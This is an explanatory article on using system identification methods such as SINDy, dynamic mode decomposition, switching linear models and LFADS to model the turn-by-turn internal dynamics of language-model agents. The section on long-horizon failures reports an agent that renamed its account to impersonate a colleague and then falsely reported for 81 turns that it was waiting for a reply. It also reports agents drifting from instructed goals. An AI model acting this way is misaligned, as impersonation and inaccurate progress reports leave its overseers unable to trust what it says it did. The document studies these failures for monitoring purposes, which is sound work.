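# System identification methods for recovering the latent dynamics of AI agents

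## What it would mean to identify the dynamics of an AI agent

System identification uses measurements of a system's inputs and outputs to infer a mathematical model of how the system changes. Engineers developed the first methods in the late 1950s, for linear systems, and have since applied them to aircraft wings, power amplifiers and distillation columns. Researchers who study brain activity or chemical reactions use them too, often with a different aim. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) describes these researchers as still asking "How does it work?" A rough model that isolates the dominant terms can be more useful to them than an accurate one that is too complex to interpret.

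An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and responding to what they return. Its internal activity changes at every step, and the question is whether system identification can find a compact rule for that change, called the agent's latent dynamics. The dynamics are "latent" because the measurements don't include the rule's variables, so an analyst has to infer them.

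### State, input, observation and rule

The usual starting point is a pair of equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the system at step t, u(t) is the external input, and f is the rule that determines the next state. The recorded observation is y(t), and g describes how it depends on the state. *Lecture 7*, from a course at MIT (Frazzoli, 2011), defines the state at a given time as the information that, together with the inputs from then on, is enough to predict the outputs uniquely, so nothing else about the past is needed.

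Suppose a thermostat turns a room's heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. In ten minutes, the room loses a tenth of the gap between its temperature and the temperature outdoors, and a running heater adds two degrees. If it is 5 degrees outside, a room at 20 degrees will be at 18.5 ten minutes later with the heater off, and at 20.5 with the heater on. The system's state therefore has to include whether the heater is on as well as the room's temperature. The outdoor temperature is the input and the thermometer reading is the observation. An engineer who had only a log of readings and outdoor temperatures would first need to work out that the log omits an on-off variable, then recover the rate of heat loss, the strength of the heater and the two switching points.

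Real records also contain disturbances, and Schoukens and Ljung add two kinds to the equations. Process noise, such as a door left open, changes the state and so affects everything afterwards. Measurement noise, such as error from a faulty thermometer, distorts a reading without changing the room. They also stress that a record can only inform a model about behaviour that occurred during the recording. For example, no method can recover the heater's strength from a record in which the heater never ran.

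### The agent as a loop

Many systems that people call agentic only reason internally and then give an answer. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that act on an environment, and characterises an agent by the mapping from its interaction history to its next action. This is the relevant sense for dynamics, because only a system that acts on an environment keeps receiving inputs.

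The loop itself is simple. The model starts from a context, which is the text it has to work with: instructions, a task, perhaps a first look at a web page. It generates some reasoning and a tool call. A surrounding program, the scaffold, executes the call, appends the result to the context and runs the model again, until the task ends or the run hits a limit. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, write the history at turn t as

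H(t) = (q, o(0), a(0), o(1), …, a(t−1), o(t))

where q is the task, each a is a response of the model and each o is the feedback that came back. The model draws its next response from a probability distribution that depends on H(t), and the environment then produces feedback that depends on both the history and the response. One trip round the loop is a turn, and one complete run on a task is an episode.

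The word "observation" can be confusing here because researchers who build agents use it for a tool result, which the agent observes. In the equations above, a tool result is an input, u(t), and the observation y(t) is whatever the researcher records about the agent, usually some of its internal activity.

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes every token through successive stages of computation called layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer updates this vector by adding first information from earlier tokens, then the result of further processing that token alone. The key-value cache stores two other sets of vectors, "keys" and "values", which the model uses to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Information never passes from later tokens to earlier ones, so a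 token's keys and values stay fixed as the text grows. Pakniyat (2026) uses this fact in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…* to prove that the cache is an exact internal state, meaning that continuing from the cache gives the same result as recomputing everything from the text.

This makes an agent an unusual subject for system identification. In the room example, the rule is unknown and part of the state is hidden. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which contain the rule, and the model's full state is in memory, but we still lack a description small enough to understand. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model that Pakniyat uses as a reference, has 12 layers and residual-stream vectors of 768 numbers. Its cache therefore holds 18,432 numbers for each token, and nearly 19 million when its context of 1,024 tokens is full. Pakniyat also shows that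 such a model, writing under a bounded context, is a Markov chain, a process in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The chain has finitely many states, but their number is more than 4,800 digits long. The models that now run agents are much larger than GPT-2-small.

Identifying an agent's dynamics therefore means finding a reduced model, in which a few variables are computed from the agent's internal activity and a rule gives their next values from their current values and the incoming tool results. Such a model may not exist. The environment also has a state (a deleted file, a half-finished payment), which the agent can access only through what the tools return.

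### Three clocks

The step from t to t+1 can mean three different things for a language model, and researchers call all three "dynamics." Pakniyat distinguishes them and complains that control theorists routinely confuse layers with tokens.

On the fastest timescale, each time step is one layer. The state moves from layer to layer within a single forward pass, the computation that produces the next token. This process is deterministic and stops after a fixed number of layers. Each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step. Mathematicians have studied these dynamics by treating tokens as particles that interact in continuous time, though Pakniyat points out that they often leave out the parts of the network that hold most of its parameters.

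On a slower timescale, each step is a token or a whole sentence within one answer. The steps are partly random because the model samples each token, but nothing arrives from outside until the answer is complete. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) use this timescale in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. They split a model's written reasoning into sentences, take the residual-stream vector at the last token of each one, and fit a switching model, in which the system moves between several simple rules. They explicitly do not claim that the same structure applies to tool use, long-horizon planning or agents.

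The slowest clock, which counts turns within an episode, is the one that matters for an agent. Its ticks are irregular, since one turn may take twenty tokens and the next several thousand. At each tick the environment inserts text that the model did not write, which Pakniyat treats as a jump in the state. Uninterrupted reasoning contains no such jumps, so a rule fitted to it may work on the token clock but not on the turn clock.

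Most published work concerns layers or tokens. Du and colleagues are among the few to take measurements turn by turn. In every turn, they read the residual stream at the end of the previous response, just before the new response begins, and at the new response's first and last tokens. The tool result arrives between the end of one response and the start of the next, so the difference between the vectors at those two points measures how far the feedback moved the state.

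*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that an agent's decisions in one turn draw on earlier turns. The experiment used a web agent that picked its next action from a list of the elements on the page, and added noise to the model's internal representation of that list. The noise changed the agent's choice when the list was its only source for the element. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier in the episode, and it recovered the element from its record of past actions.

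### Failures that build up over many turns

The turn clock is of practical interest because some failures can't be explained by any single step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. Each report was reasonable given the one before. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs, using a language model to annotate them, and found that the original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed.

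In terms of the equations, an agent that persists with a refuted plan looks like a system whose input barely changes its state. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) comes close to measuring this by questioning agents about a fact of their environment before an action, after the action, and again after they received its result. After acting, the agents formed a strong, mistaken belief about what they had achieved, and the contradicting result shifted it only slightly. The pattern seems to be common, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs of agents doing scientific tasks and found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

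Goal drift is the other standard example. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, defined it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions, and found some in every agent they tested, over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Newer models mostly do not drift under the same pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave GPT-4o-mini and several newer models a simulated stock-trading job with instructions to maximise profit, and added messages that pushed them towards cutting emissions instead. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini drifted. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several of them continued the drift. Their weights and stated goal were the same in both experiments and only the history differed, so their behaviour depended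 on a state.

None of this shows that a compact internal variable exists. The history that Menon and colleagues supplied was plain text, and a model might simply continue the pattern in it. The hope is that something like "commitment to the current plan" is a quantity inside the model that rises over several turns and becomes readable before the behaviour goes wrong. Aghzal and colleagues think that commitment may well form gradually, with no single step at which it is cleanly represented. If so, following the state from turn to turn might reveal commitment that a method inspecting one step at a time could miss.

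### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose that someone records an agent's internal activity over many episodes and fits a reduced model to it, whether a short explicit formula or a set of rules with switches between them. The result could support any of three claims:

1. The fitted model predicts the agent's later internal states, given the earlier ones and the inputs.
2. Its variables correspond to something that the agent uses in producing its behaviour.
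3. Its equations stay right when someone intervenes, for example by altering the internal state or replacing a tool result.

Over a run of similar winter days, the temperature in a room follows a daily pattern, so a model whose only variable is the hour of the day will predict it quite well. But the hour doesn't cause the temperature to change. If someone switches the heater off at noon, this model will still predict the usual afternoon temperatures, while a model that includes the heater and heat loss will correctly predict the cooling.

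Claims about prediction also vary in strength. Predicting one step ahead from true measurements is much easier than rollout prediction, in which the model runs forward on its own output for many steps. Schoukens and Ljung point out that a very simple linear model can often predict one step ahead if the measurements are close together in time. In the room, predicting that the temperature will be the same as it was ten minutes ago is rarely off by more than a degree or two. An agent whose internal state changes little from turn to turn would be just as easy to predict one step ahead, and doing so would be equally weak evidence that the model had captured the agent's dynamics.

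Showing that a language model uses a variable requires more than being able to name it. Harrasse and colleagues fitted a model with regimes, which are periods during which one rule governs the state. They compared these regimes with stages of reasoning they had defined by hand and found that different stages corresponded to different regimes. This makes the regimes easier to interpret, but it does not show whether the language model's computation depends on them.

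Interventions can settle more if researchers first use the equations to predict their effects. Harrasse and colleagues also shifted the internal activity of an ordinary model towards the transitions they had found in a version trained for reasoning, and the ordinary model then solved some hard problems it had been failing. This is evidence that the fitted dynamics capture something with causal influence. To support the third claim, the equations would also have to predict what a given intervention will do and by how much.

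How much of this someone needs depends on the use. An alarm that warns an operator when a run is going wrong can rely on prediction alone, as long as new runs resemble the old ones. Explaining why a run failed requires variables that the agent actually used. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, asks in its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, how to "detect and intervene on" strategies whose harm appears only after many steps. Prediction might be enough to detect them, but the fitted equations can guide the choice of intervention only if they remain true after someone intervenes.

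## How the main methods work

Infinitely many rules fit any finite record, so a system identification method has to restrict which rules it considers. SINDy looks for a short formula. Dynamic mode decomposition fits a single linear rule, and switching models fit several linear rules with jumps between them. LFADS trains a recurrent neural network, which can represent almost any rule but doesn't express it as a formula.

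A system with one variable is enough to show much of what these methods can and can't do. Suppose that x changes at the rate

dx/dt = 2x − 0.5x³

Near zero, the linear term dominates and pushes x away from zero. Further out, the cubic term dominates and pulls x back. x stops changing at 0, 2 and −2, which are called fixed points. The slightest disturbance drives x away from 0, and it then settles at 2 if it is positive or −2 if it is negative. States where the system settles, here 2 and −2, are called attractors. One could think of x as an agent's leaning between two plans, with zero meaning undecided.

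### SINDy

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy. Their starting point was that the equations of most physical systems contain only a few terms. The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure every state variable at many moments.
2. Estimate each variable's rate of change at those moments, usually from the differences between neighbouring measurements.
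3. Build a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, x² and x³, and compute the value of each term at every measurement.
4. Find the coefficients that best reproduce the rates of change by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.
5. Set every coefficient smaller than a chosen cutoff to zero, fit the remaining terms again, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

In matrix form, steps 3 to 5 solve dX/dt ≈ Θ(X)Ξ. Each row of X is one measurement, Θ(X) has a column for each candidate term, and Ξ holds the coefficients, most of which should be zero.

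Suppose an analyst doesn't know the rule for x but has measured it at five values, taken from several runs. The estimated rates are off by up to 0.1:

| x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| estimated dx/dt | −1.4 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −7.6 |

With the library 1, x, x² and x³, the first least-squares fit gives

dx/dt = −0.04 + 2.00x + 0.09x² − 0.53x³

A cutoff of 0.2 removes the constant and the quadratic term. Fitting the two surviving terms again gives

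dx/dt = 2.01x − 0.505x³

Both coefficients are above the cutoff, so the procedure stops. The cubic coefficient is now closer to its true value of −0.5, because without the spurious terms the equation fits less of the measurement error. The improvement is larger far from the data. At x = 10, where the true rate is −480, the final equation gives −485 and the first fit gives −504.

The choice of cutoff can change the model's behavior substantially. A cutoff of 0.6 would have removed the cubic term as well, and the refit would have given dx/dt = −1.32x. In that system x decays to zero from every starting point, so the two attractors disappear. Brunton and colleagues choose the cutoff by testing models on held-out data and finding the point where extra terms stop improving accuracy much. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga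 and colleagues, 2026) also describes fitting the model many times to resampled data and checking which terms keep appearing.

The library matters just as much, since SINDy can't find a term that the library leaves out. *Ensemble-SINDy* recommends starting with low-order polynomials and adding terms until the models are both sparse and accurate. Starting with a large library can make the identification fail. When Brunton and colleagues simulated a linear system with three variables, SINDy found the right equations with polynomials up to second or third order. It failed with fourth- and fifth-order terms, because combinations of the extra terms could imitate the linear ones.

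Noise causes the most error in step 2, when the record is differentiated. Li and colleagues give the example of an error shaped like a sine wave. Differentiating multiplies the size of the error by its frequency, so an error of size 0.01 that oscillates at a frequency of 100 becomes an error of size 1 in the rate of change. Smoothing helps, and so do versions of SINDy that use integrals instead of derivatives. Agents avoid this problem because they act in discrete turns, so the model can predict the next state directly, as x(t+1) = Θ(x(t))Ξ, without a derivative. Known inputs such as tool results can be added to the library as variables.

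SINDy also depends on what the record happens to cover. Brunton and colleagues applied it to a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, where vortices peel off behind the cylinder in a regular rhythm. Experts had needed nearly 30 years to explain the mathematics of this flow. The accepted model has two variables, x and y, for the oscillation and a third, z, for the slower change in the average flow. Its first equation is

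dx/dt = μx − ωy + Axz

where μ, ω and A are constants. SINDy found equations of this form from data that included the flow's approach to its steady rhythm. When the researchers left out the approach, SINDy returned cubic terms instead. The reason is that z equals x² + y² once the rhythm has settled, so Axz and Ax(x² + y²) are the same number at every point in the record. The cubic equation describes the settled flow correctly and is wrong about how the flow gets there. Ordinary runs of an agent may have the same gap, if they rarely visit the states in which two candidate rules would disagree.

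### Too many terms for a residual stream

A library of every polynomial term up to quadratic in n variables has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 entries, or 66 for 10 variables. Many small open-weight models have a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which would need a library of about 8.4 million entries. Adding cubic terms raises these counts to 286 and about 11.5 billion.

Least squares needs many more measurements than terms. With 50 turns per episode and one measurement per turn, it would take about 170,000 episodes just to match the number of terms in the quadratic library. Each of the 4,096 variables also needs its own equation, so there are about 34 billion coefficients in total. Brunton and colleagues, who were not writing about language models, call the method "prohibitive for a large state dimension".

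The usual remedy is to reduce the number of variables before fitting. Brunton and colleagues described each snapshot of the cylinder flow with 292,500 numbers and used the singular value decomposition to find a few patterns that account for most of the variation. They then used SINDy to fit a model with three variables. With ten variables instead of 4,096, a quadratic model of an agent would have a manageable 660 coefficients.

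This kind of reduction is linear and keeps whatever varies most, but neither property guarantees good variables for the dynamics. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (Champion, Lusch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a video of a swinging pendulum. One number, the angle, describes the pendulum's position, but no linear combination of pixel brightnesses recovers it. In an agent, the patterns that vary most might reflect the topic of the latest web page, while a component that varies little carries the plan.

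### SINDy autoencoders

Champion and colleagues therefore learn the variables and the equation together. An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses a measurement x into a few variables z, and the decoder reconstructs x from z. Their method fits a SINDy equation to z during training and minimises a sum of four quantities:

- the error in reconstructing x
- the error in predicting dz/dt with the SINDy equation
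- the error in predicting dx/dt, after passing the SINDy prediction through the decoder
- the sum of the absolute sizes of the SINDy coefficients, which pushes the equation towards having few terms

An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input won't necessarily find variables with simple dynamics, so training also minimizes the two prediction errors. Shrinking z could reduce the error in dz/dt without improving the predictions, but it wouldn't reduce the error in dx/dt, which is measured in the original units. At fixed intervals during training, the method also permanently sets small coefficients to zero, as in ordinary SINDy.

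The main test used the Lorenz system, three chaotic equations, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Champion and colleagues mixed the three variables and their cubes into 128 measured quantities. The method returned a model with seven terms that did not look like the Lorenz equations, but after a suitable change of variables it had the same terms, with coefficients close to the true ones.

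The results on the pendulum video were less reassuring, since five of the ten training runs found the correct equation. Researchers can tell which five because the pendulum's equation is already known. For an agent there would be no known equation to compare with, so they would have to check whether the runs agree with each other, and half of these runs would have failed that check.

Champion and colleagues also say the method needs almost noise-free measurements. Later work has tried to relax this requirement. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (Ding, 2026) adds a network that estimates the measurement error and subtracts it before the data enter the autoencoder, though the test is again the Lorenz system. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder* (Gao, Williams and Kutz, 2025) drops the encoder.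 A recurrent network computes the latent variables from the recent history of a few sensors, and training gradually pulls these variables towards a path that a SINDy equation can generate. Using a history makes sense when a single measurement doesn't contain the whole state.

### Dynamic mode decomposition and the Koopman operator

Dynamic mode decomposition, or DMD, comes from the study of fluids and makes a much simpler assumption. It looks for one matrix A such that

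x(t+1) ≈ A x(t)

for every pair of successive snapshots. Least squares gives the matrix in one calculation. The useful output is its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of activity that A only multiplies by a number, and the number is its eigenvalue.

An eigenvalue of 0.9 means the pattern loses a tenth of its strength at every step, so it halves in about seven steps. At 0.99, halving takes about 69 steps. If the eigenvalue is above 1, the pattern grows. Oscillating patterns have complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs. A pair with size 0.98 and an angle of 36 degrees describes a cycle that takes ten steps and loses 2% of its strength at each one. If one eigenvalue is exactly 1 and the others are well below it, the system has a line attractor, a line along which the state stays wherever an input puts it. A lasting commitment inside an agent might appear as a line attractor.

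A matrix for 4,096 variables has nearly 17 million entries, but an episode of 50 turns supplies only 49 pairs of snapshots. With so few pairs, many different matrices fit the data perfectly, even if the data are random noise. Analysts avoid this by first projecting the data onto a few patterns, again with the singular value decomposition. Measurement noise also tends to shrink the estimated eigenvalues towards zero, which makes a lasting pattern appear to fade.

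Brunton and colleagues point out that SINDy becomes DMD if the time steps are discrete and the library contains only the state variables. DMD fits a linear model, which limits its use because most systems aren't linear.

The Koopman operator offers a way round this. Instead of following the state, one follows functions of the state, such as x², and asks how their values change from one step to the next. If F is the rule that moves the system forward by one step, the Koopman operator K turns any function g into its value one step later:

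(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even if F is not, because adding two functions and then moving forward gives the same result as moving forward and then adding. But K acts on infinitely many functions, and a computer can only handle finitely many. The method is exact if someone finds a small set of functions whose next values depend only on one another.

Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Koopman Invariant Subspaces and Finite Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, give a system for which this is possible:

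dx₁/dt = μx₁

dx₂/dt = λ(x₂ − x₁²)

The x₁² term makes the second equation nonlinear. Analysts remove this nonlinearity by treating x₁² as a third variable, y, a step they call lifting. The rate of change of y is 2x₁ times the rate of change of x₁, which equals 2μy. All three equations are then linear in x₁, x₂ and y, without any approximation.

Lifting fails for the example with two attractors. Predicting x requires x³, which changes at the rate 6x³ − 1.5x⁵, so the set also needs x⁵, which in turn requires x⁷, and so on without end. The 2016 paper shows that no finite linear model that includes the state can exactly represent a system with several isolated fixed points, because a linear system can have at most one. An agent that can settle on either of two plans would be such a system. A linear model could still approximate it well close to one plan or along the approach to it.

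In practice, analysts choose a dictionary of functions, apply all of them to the data and fit the matrix as before. This can produce spurious eigenvalues. A matrix for 100 functions always has 100 eigenvalues, whether or not the system has 100 patterns that grow, fade or oscillate at fixed rates. If the next values of the chosen functions depend on functions outside the dictionary, least squares approximates the missing part using the functions in the dictionary, and some of the eigenvalues then result from the omitted functions rather than from the system's dynamics.

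Residual DMD tests directly whether each eigenvalue of the matrix is genuine. Each eigenvector defines a function φ, and if its eigenvalue λ is genuine, φ(x(t+1)) should equal λφ(x(t)) throughout the data. The method measures the discrepancy between the two and discards eigenvalues for which it is large. In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a version that trains a small neural network to find functions with small discrepancies, and they apply it to the last-layer activity of language models as they reason. They expect spurious eigenvalues to be a particular problem in complex systems whose behaviour can't be broken down into separate frequencies, and a language model may well be such a system.

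### Switching linear models

A switching linear dynamical system keeps linear rules but uses several of them. In regime k, the state follows

x(t+1) = A_k x(t) + b_k + noise

A hidden variable records which regime is active, and a table gives the probability of switching from each regime to each other one. The constant b_k lets each regime have its own fixed point, which isn't possible in a single linear model. Harrasse and colleagues used a model of this type for written reasoning.

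For the two-attractor example with a time step of 0.1, three linear regimes approximate the dynamics reasonably well. Near zero, x(t+1) = 1.22x(t), so x moves away from zero. Near 2, x(t+1) = 0.67x(t) + 0.66, so the distance to 2 shrinks by a third at every step. The equation near −2 is the same except that the constant is negative. If x represented an agent's state, the agent would be undecided in the regime near zero and committed in the other two.

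The usual way to fit such a model is expectation-maximization, which alternates between two calculations. The first uses the current rules, which begin as a guess, to estimate the probability that each rule was active at each time step. The second refits each rule by least squares, weighting each time step by that probability, and updates the table of switching probabilities. No round makes the fit worse, but the procedure can get stuck at a mediocre solution, so analysts run it from many starting points.

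The first calculation is exact if the analyst observes x directly. If x is hidden too, an exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of regimes. Four regimes over 50 turns give about 10³⁰ sequences, so analysts approximate. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) uses Gibbs sampling, which draws the regimes, the states and the rules in turn, each at random given the current values of the others. After many rounds, the draws show which explanations are plausible and how uncertain they are.

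Their paper is mainly about when the switches happen. In the ordinary model, the next regime depends only on the present one. In the recurrent version, the probability of the next regime also depends on the present state, through a logistic regression on x(t) that can include external inputs. This divides the state space into regions with flat boundaries, and the system tends to switch regimes when it crosses a boundary.

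Linderman and colleagues illustrate the difference between ordinary and recurrent switching models with a simulated car on an oval track, which follows one of four rules at any time. Both models can represent the straights and the turns. When run freely, the ordinary model starts each turn at a random moment because the car's position doesn't affect when it switches rules, and the path soon stops resembling an oval. The recurrent model learns that turns begin at the ends of the straights, so it produces laps. For an AI agent, knowing which state or tool result makes it abandon a plan is much more useful than knowing only that it sometimes does.

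Someone has to choose the number of regimes. Adding one always improves the fit to the data, so analysts often use an information criterion that charges for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = p ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. The model with the lowest value wins. With a state of ten variables, going from four regimes to five adds about 174 parameters. Given 5,000 observations, the fifth regime has to raise ln(L) by about 740 to pay for itself.

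The number of regimes the criterion selects is easy to over-interpret. The two-attractor example follows one smooth rule and has no regimes, but ten straight segments approximate its curve better than three, and with enough data the criterion will select ten. So if the real dynamics are smooth, the selected number reflects the size of the dataset more than the system. Sharp switches also distort smooth dynamics near the boundaries, and *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) lists these unnatural artifacts among the practical limitations of the recurrent model.

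### LFADS and other recurrent networks

Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, gave up on writing down the rule. Latent factor analysis via dynamical systems, which they designed for recordings of neurons, trains a recurrent network to generate the data. A recurrent network has an internal state h that it updates at every step:

h(t) = RNN(h(t−1), u(t))

z(t) = W h(t)

r(t) = exp(V z(t))

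Here z holds the few latent factors, r holds each neuron's firing rate, and W and V are matrices (the equations omit constant offsets). The model treats the recorded spikes as random events with these rates. A language model's activity consists of continuous numbers, so one would replace this last step with an ordinary noise model.

LFADS needs an initial state and the inputs u to run the network, and it infers both from the data. An encoder network reads the whole recording of a trial, forwards and backwards, and estimates the initial state. At each step, a second network, the controller, compares the encoder's summary with the generator's current output and supplies an input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises initial states and inputs that depart from a simple default distribution. Because of this penalty, the controller should supply an input only when the generator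 can't reproduce the data without one.

For each trial, the method produces a smooth trajectory, an initial state and an estimate of when an outside input disturbed the system. For an agent, the analyst already knows when the tool results arrived and what they contained, so the network could take them as observed inputs. Sussillo and colleagues describe this option but don't implement it.

The rule is stored in the network's weights. A recurrent network of this type with 64 units and two inputs has about 13,000 weights, which nobody can read as an equation. Researchers can study the trained network by searching for its fixed points and fitting a linear rule around each one. This can reveal attractors and their decay rates in the fitted network, but the original system may not share them.

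*Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that came after LFADS. Neural differential equations use a network to compute the rate of change in continuous time. Low-rank recurrent networks restrict the connections so that analysts can calculate the fixed points instead of searching for them. The survey also covers methods that don't learn a rule for the next state. CEBRA only learns coordinates, and the Neural Data Transformer reconstructs neural activity by attending to the entire recording. Since a model can reconstruct activity without learning such a rule, a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the model has learned the right dynamics, or any dynamics.

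### One-step and rollout prediction

A poor model from any of the four families can still make accurate one-step predictions. Suppose that a pattern in an agent's activity has an eigenvalue of 0.99, but DMD estimates 0.95 because of noise. The one-step prediction is off by only 4%. After 50 steps, though, 61% of the pattern remains in the agent and only 8% in the model. If the pattern represented an early commitment, the model would wrongly predict that it had almost disappeared.

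Errors like this accumulate in a rollout until they are visible. The LFADS encoder takes the whole trial as input, including the part being reconstructed, so the model's smooth trajectories are not forecasts. A fair rollout would infer the initial state from the opening steps alone and run the generator from there.

Rollouts can also be too strict a test. On the Lorenz system, Champion and colleagues' equation explained almost all the variation in the rates of change. Its simulations stayed within 1% of the true trajectory for the length of the training runs, then drifted away. Even the true Lorenz equations would drift away if the starting point were slightly wrong. For a chaotic or random system, it makes more sense to check whether long simulations have the right statistics.

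*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives models separate scores for the "weather forecast", which measures error over the early steps of a rollout, and the "climate forecast", which compares statistics much later. A perfect score on each is 100. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. In one set of results, a standard recurrent network scored 99 for weather and 52 for climate, while a model called Spacetime scored 19 and 84.

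Agents add another problem, because a rollout needs tool results. If the analyst supplies the recorded results, they reveal information about the agent's true state. For example, an error message from a payment page shows that the agent tried to pay. A model could use this information at every turn to stay close to the agent's actual behavior, even if its rule for updating the state were useless. One way to check for this is to compare the model with one that receives the same tool results but has no memory.

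### Which methods return governing equations

A governing equation, in the strict sense, is an explicit formula for the next state, or for the rate of change, given the present state and input. Of the four families, only SINDy is designed to find one for a nonlinear system. DMD also returns a formula, but it is only a linear approximation unless the system is linear in the chosen functions. A switching model returns an explicit formula for each regime and the probabilities of moving between regimes, though for a smooth system these formulas are local approximations. LFADS returns a neural network rather than an explicit formula.

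SINDy's advantage shrinks when it works on learned variables, as it would have to for an agent. A SINDy autoencoder gives a short equation for z, but a neural network defines z, so the variables may be hard to interpret even though the equation is readable. Gao and colleagues also note that infinitely many latent representations can be equally valid, so two analysts could fit the same agent and publish equations with different terms that are both correct. The Lorenz test showed how unfamiliar a correct equation can look in different variables.

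## What theory allows for a transformer agent

The exact update rule of an open-weight model is already known, so the question is whether a much smaller rule can replace it. Theory can help determine when such a reduced model exists.

Write X for the full internal state, u for the incoming text and φ for the exact rule, so that X(t+1) = φ(X(t), u(t)). A reduced model keeps a few variables, z = r(X). These variables are closed if some function F satisfies

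r(φ(X, u)) = F(r(X), u)

for every state the system can reach. In other words, z and the input are enough to compute the next z.

Suppose two rooms are warmer than the air outside, and each loses a tenth of its excess temperature every ten minutes. The total excess also shrinks by a tenth, so it is closed, meaning that its current value determines its next one. If the second room loses a fifth instead, the total is no longer closed, because a total of 10 degrees becomes 9 if the excess is all in the first room and 8 if it is all in the second. An analyst who recorded only the total might mistake this variation for noise.

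Closure isn't enough, since a constant is closed too. The variables also have to predict something worth knowing, such as the agent's next action.

### The exact state grows with every token

The exact state in Pakniyat's proof is the set of all keys and values, from every layer and every attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer that pass information between tokens). When a token w arrives,

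X(n+1) = φ(X(n), w)

scores for the next token = η(X(n), w)

Here φ computes the new token's keys and values from the token and the existing cache, then appends them to the cache. The function η gives the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the cache plus the latest token's final-layer vector, which determines those probabilities. With this state, decoding is a first-order Markov process. Tool results go through the same update, except that the environment chooses the tokens.

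Most textbook methods assume that the state has a fixed size, but the cache grows at every step. In *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, Sagawa (2026) notes that the cache has the right recursive form but that its dimension grows linearly with the length of the text. Each token adds 136 kilobytes to the cache of Gemma 3-4B, a small open-weight model, according to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

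Qasim and colleagues also show that the cache holds nothing that the residual stream lacks. For a token at position p whose residual-stream vector on entering a layer is h(p), the layer's key and value are

K(p) = R(p) · norm(h(p)) · W_K

V(p) = norm(h(p)) · W_V

where norm rescales the vector, W_K and W_V are fixed weights, and R(p) is a rotation that depends only on the position. The vectors of all positions at one layer therefore determine everything that happens in the layers above. At the bottom of the network, these vectors just encode which tokens are in the text, so the text is an exact state as well.

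### One vector per step is not a state in general

Researchers usually record much less than this, often only the residual stream at the last token. Sagawa writes the last token's final-layer vector as

h(t) = Φ(y(1), …, y(t))

where y(1) to y(t) are the tokens so far, and the next token's probabilities are softmax(W h(t)). The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The vector h(t) therefore contains everything needed to predict the next token. But in general h(t+1) is not a function of h(t) and y(t+1), because attention reaches back over the whole history. The last-token vector is then not Markovian, even together with the token.

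The current output of a single attention head doesn't determine its next output. The output is a weighted average of the values in the cache, and every new token sets new weights. Suppose the cache holds the values 1 and 5, and the current token weights them equally, so the output is 3. If the next token puts all its weight on the second value, the output becomes 5. If the cache held 2 and 4 instead, the same weights would also give 3 now, but 4 at the next step.

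Exact coincidences like this almost never occur in a complete model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard random initialisation and training, different prompts give different last-token vectors with probability one. The paper also reports a comparison of about 5 billion pairs of prompts, which found no pair that shared a vector.

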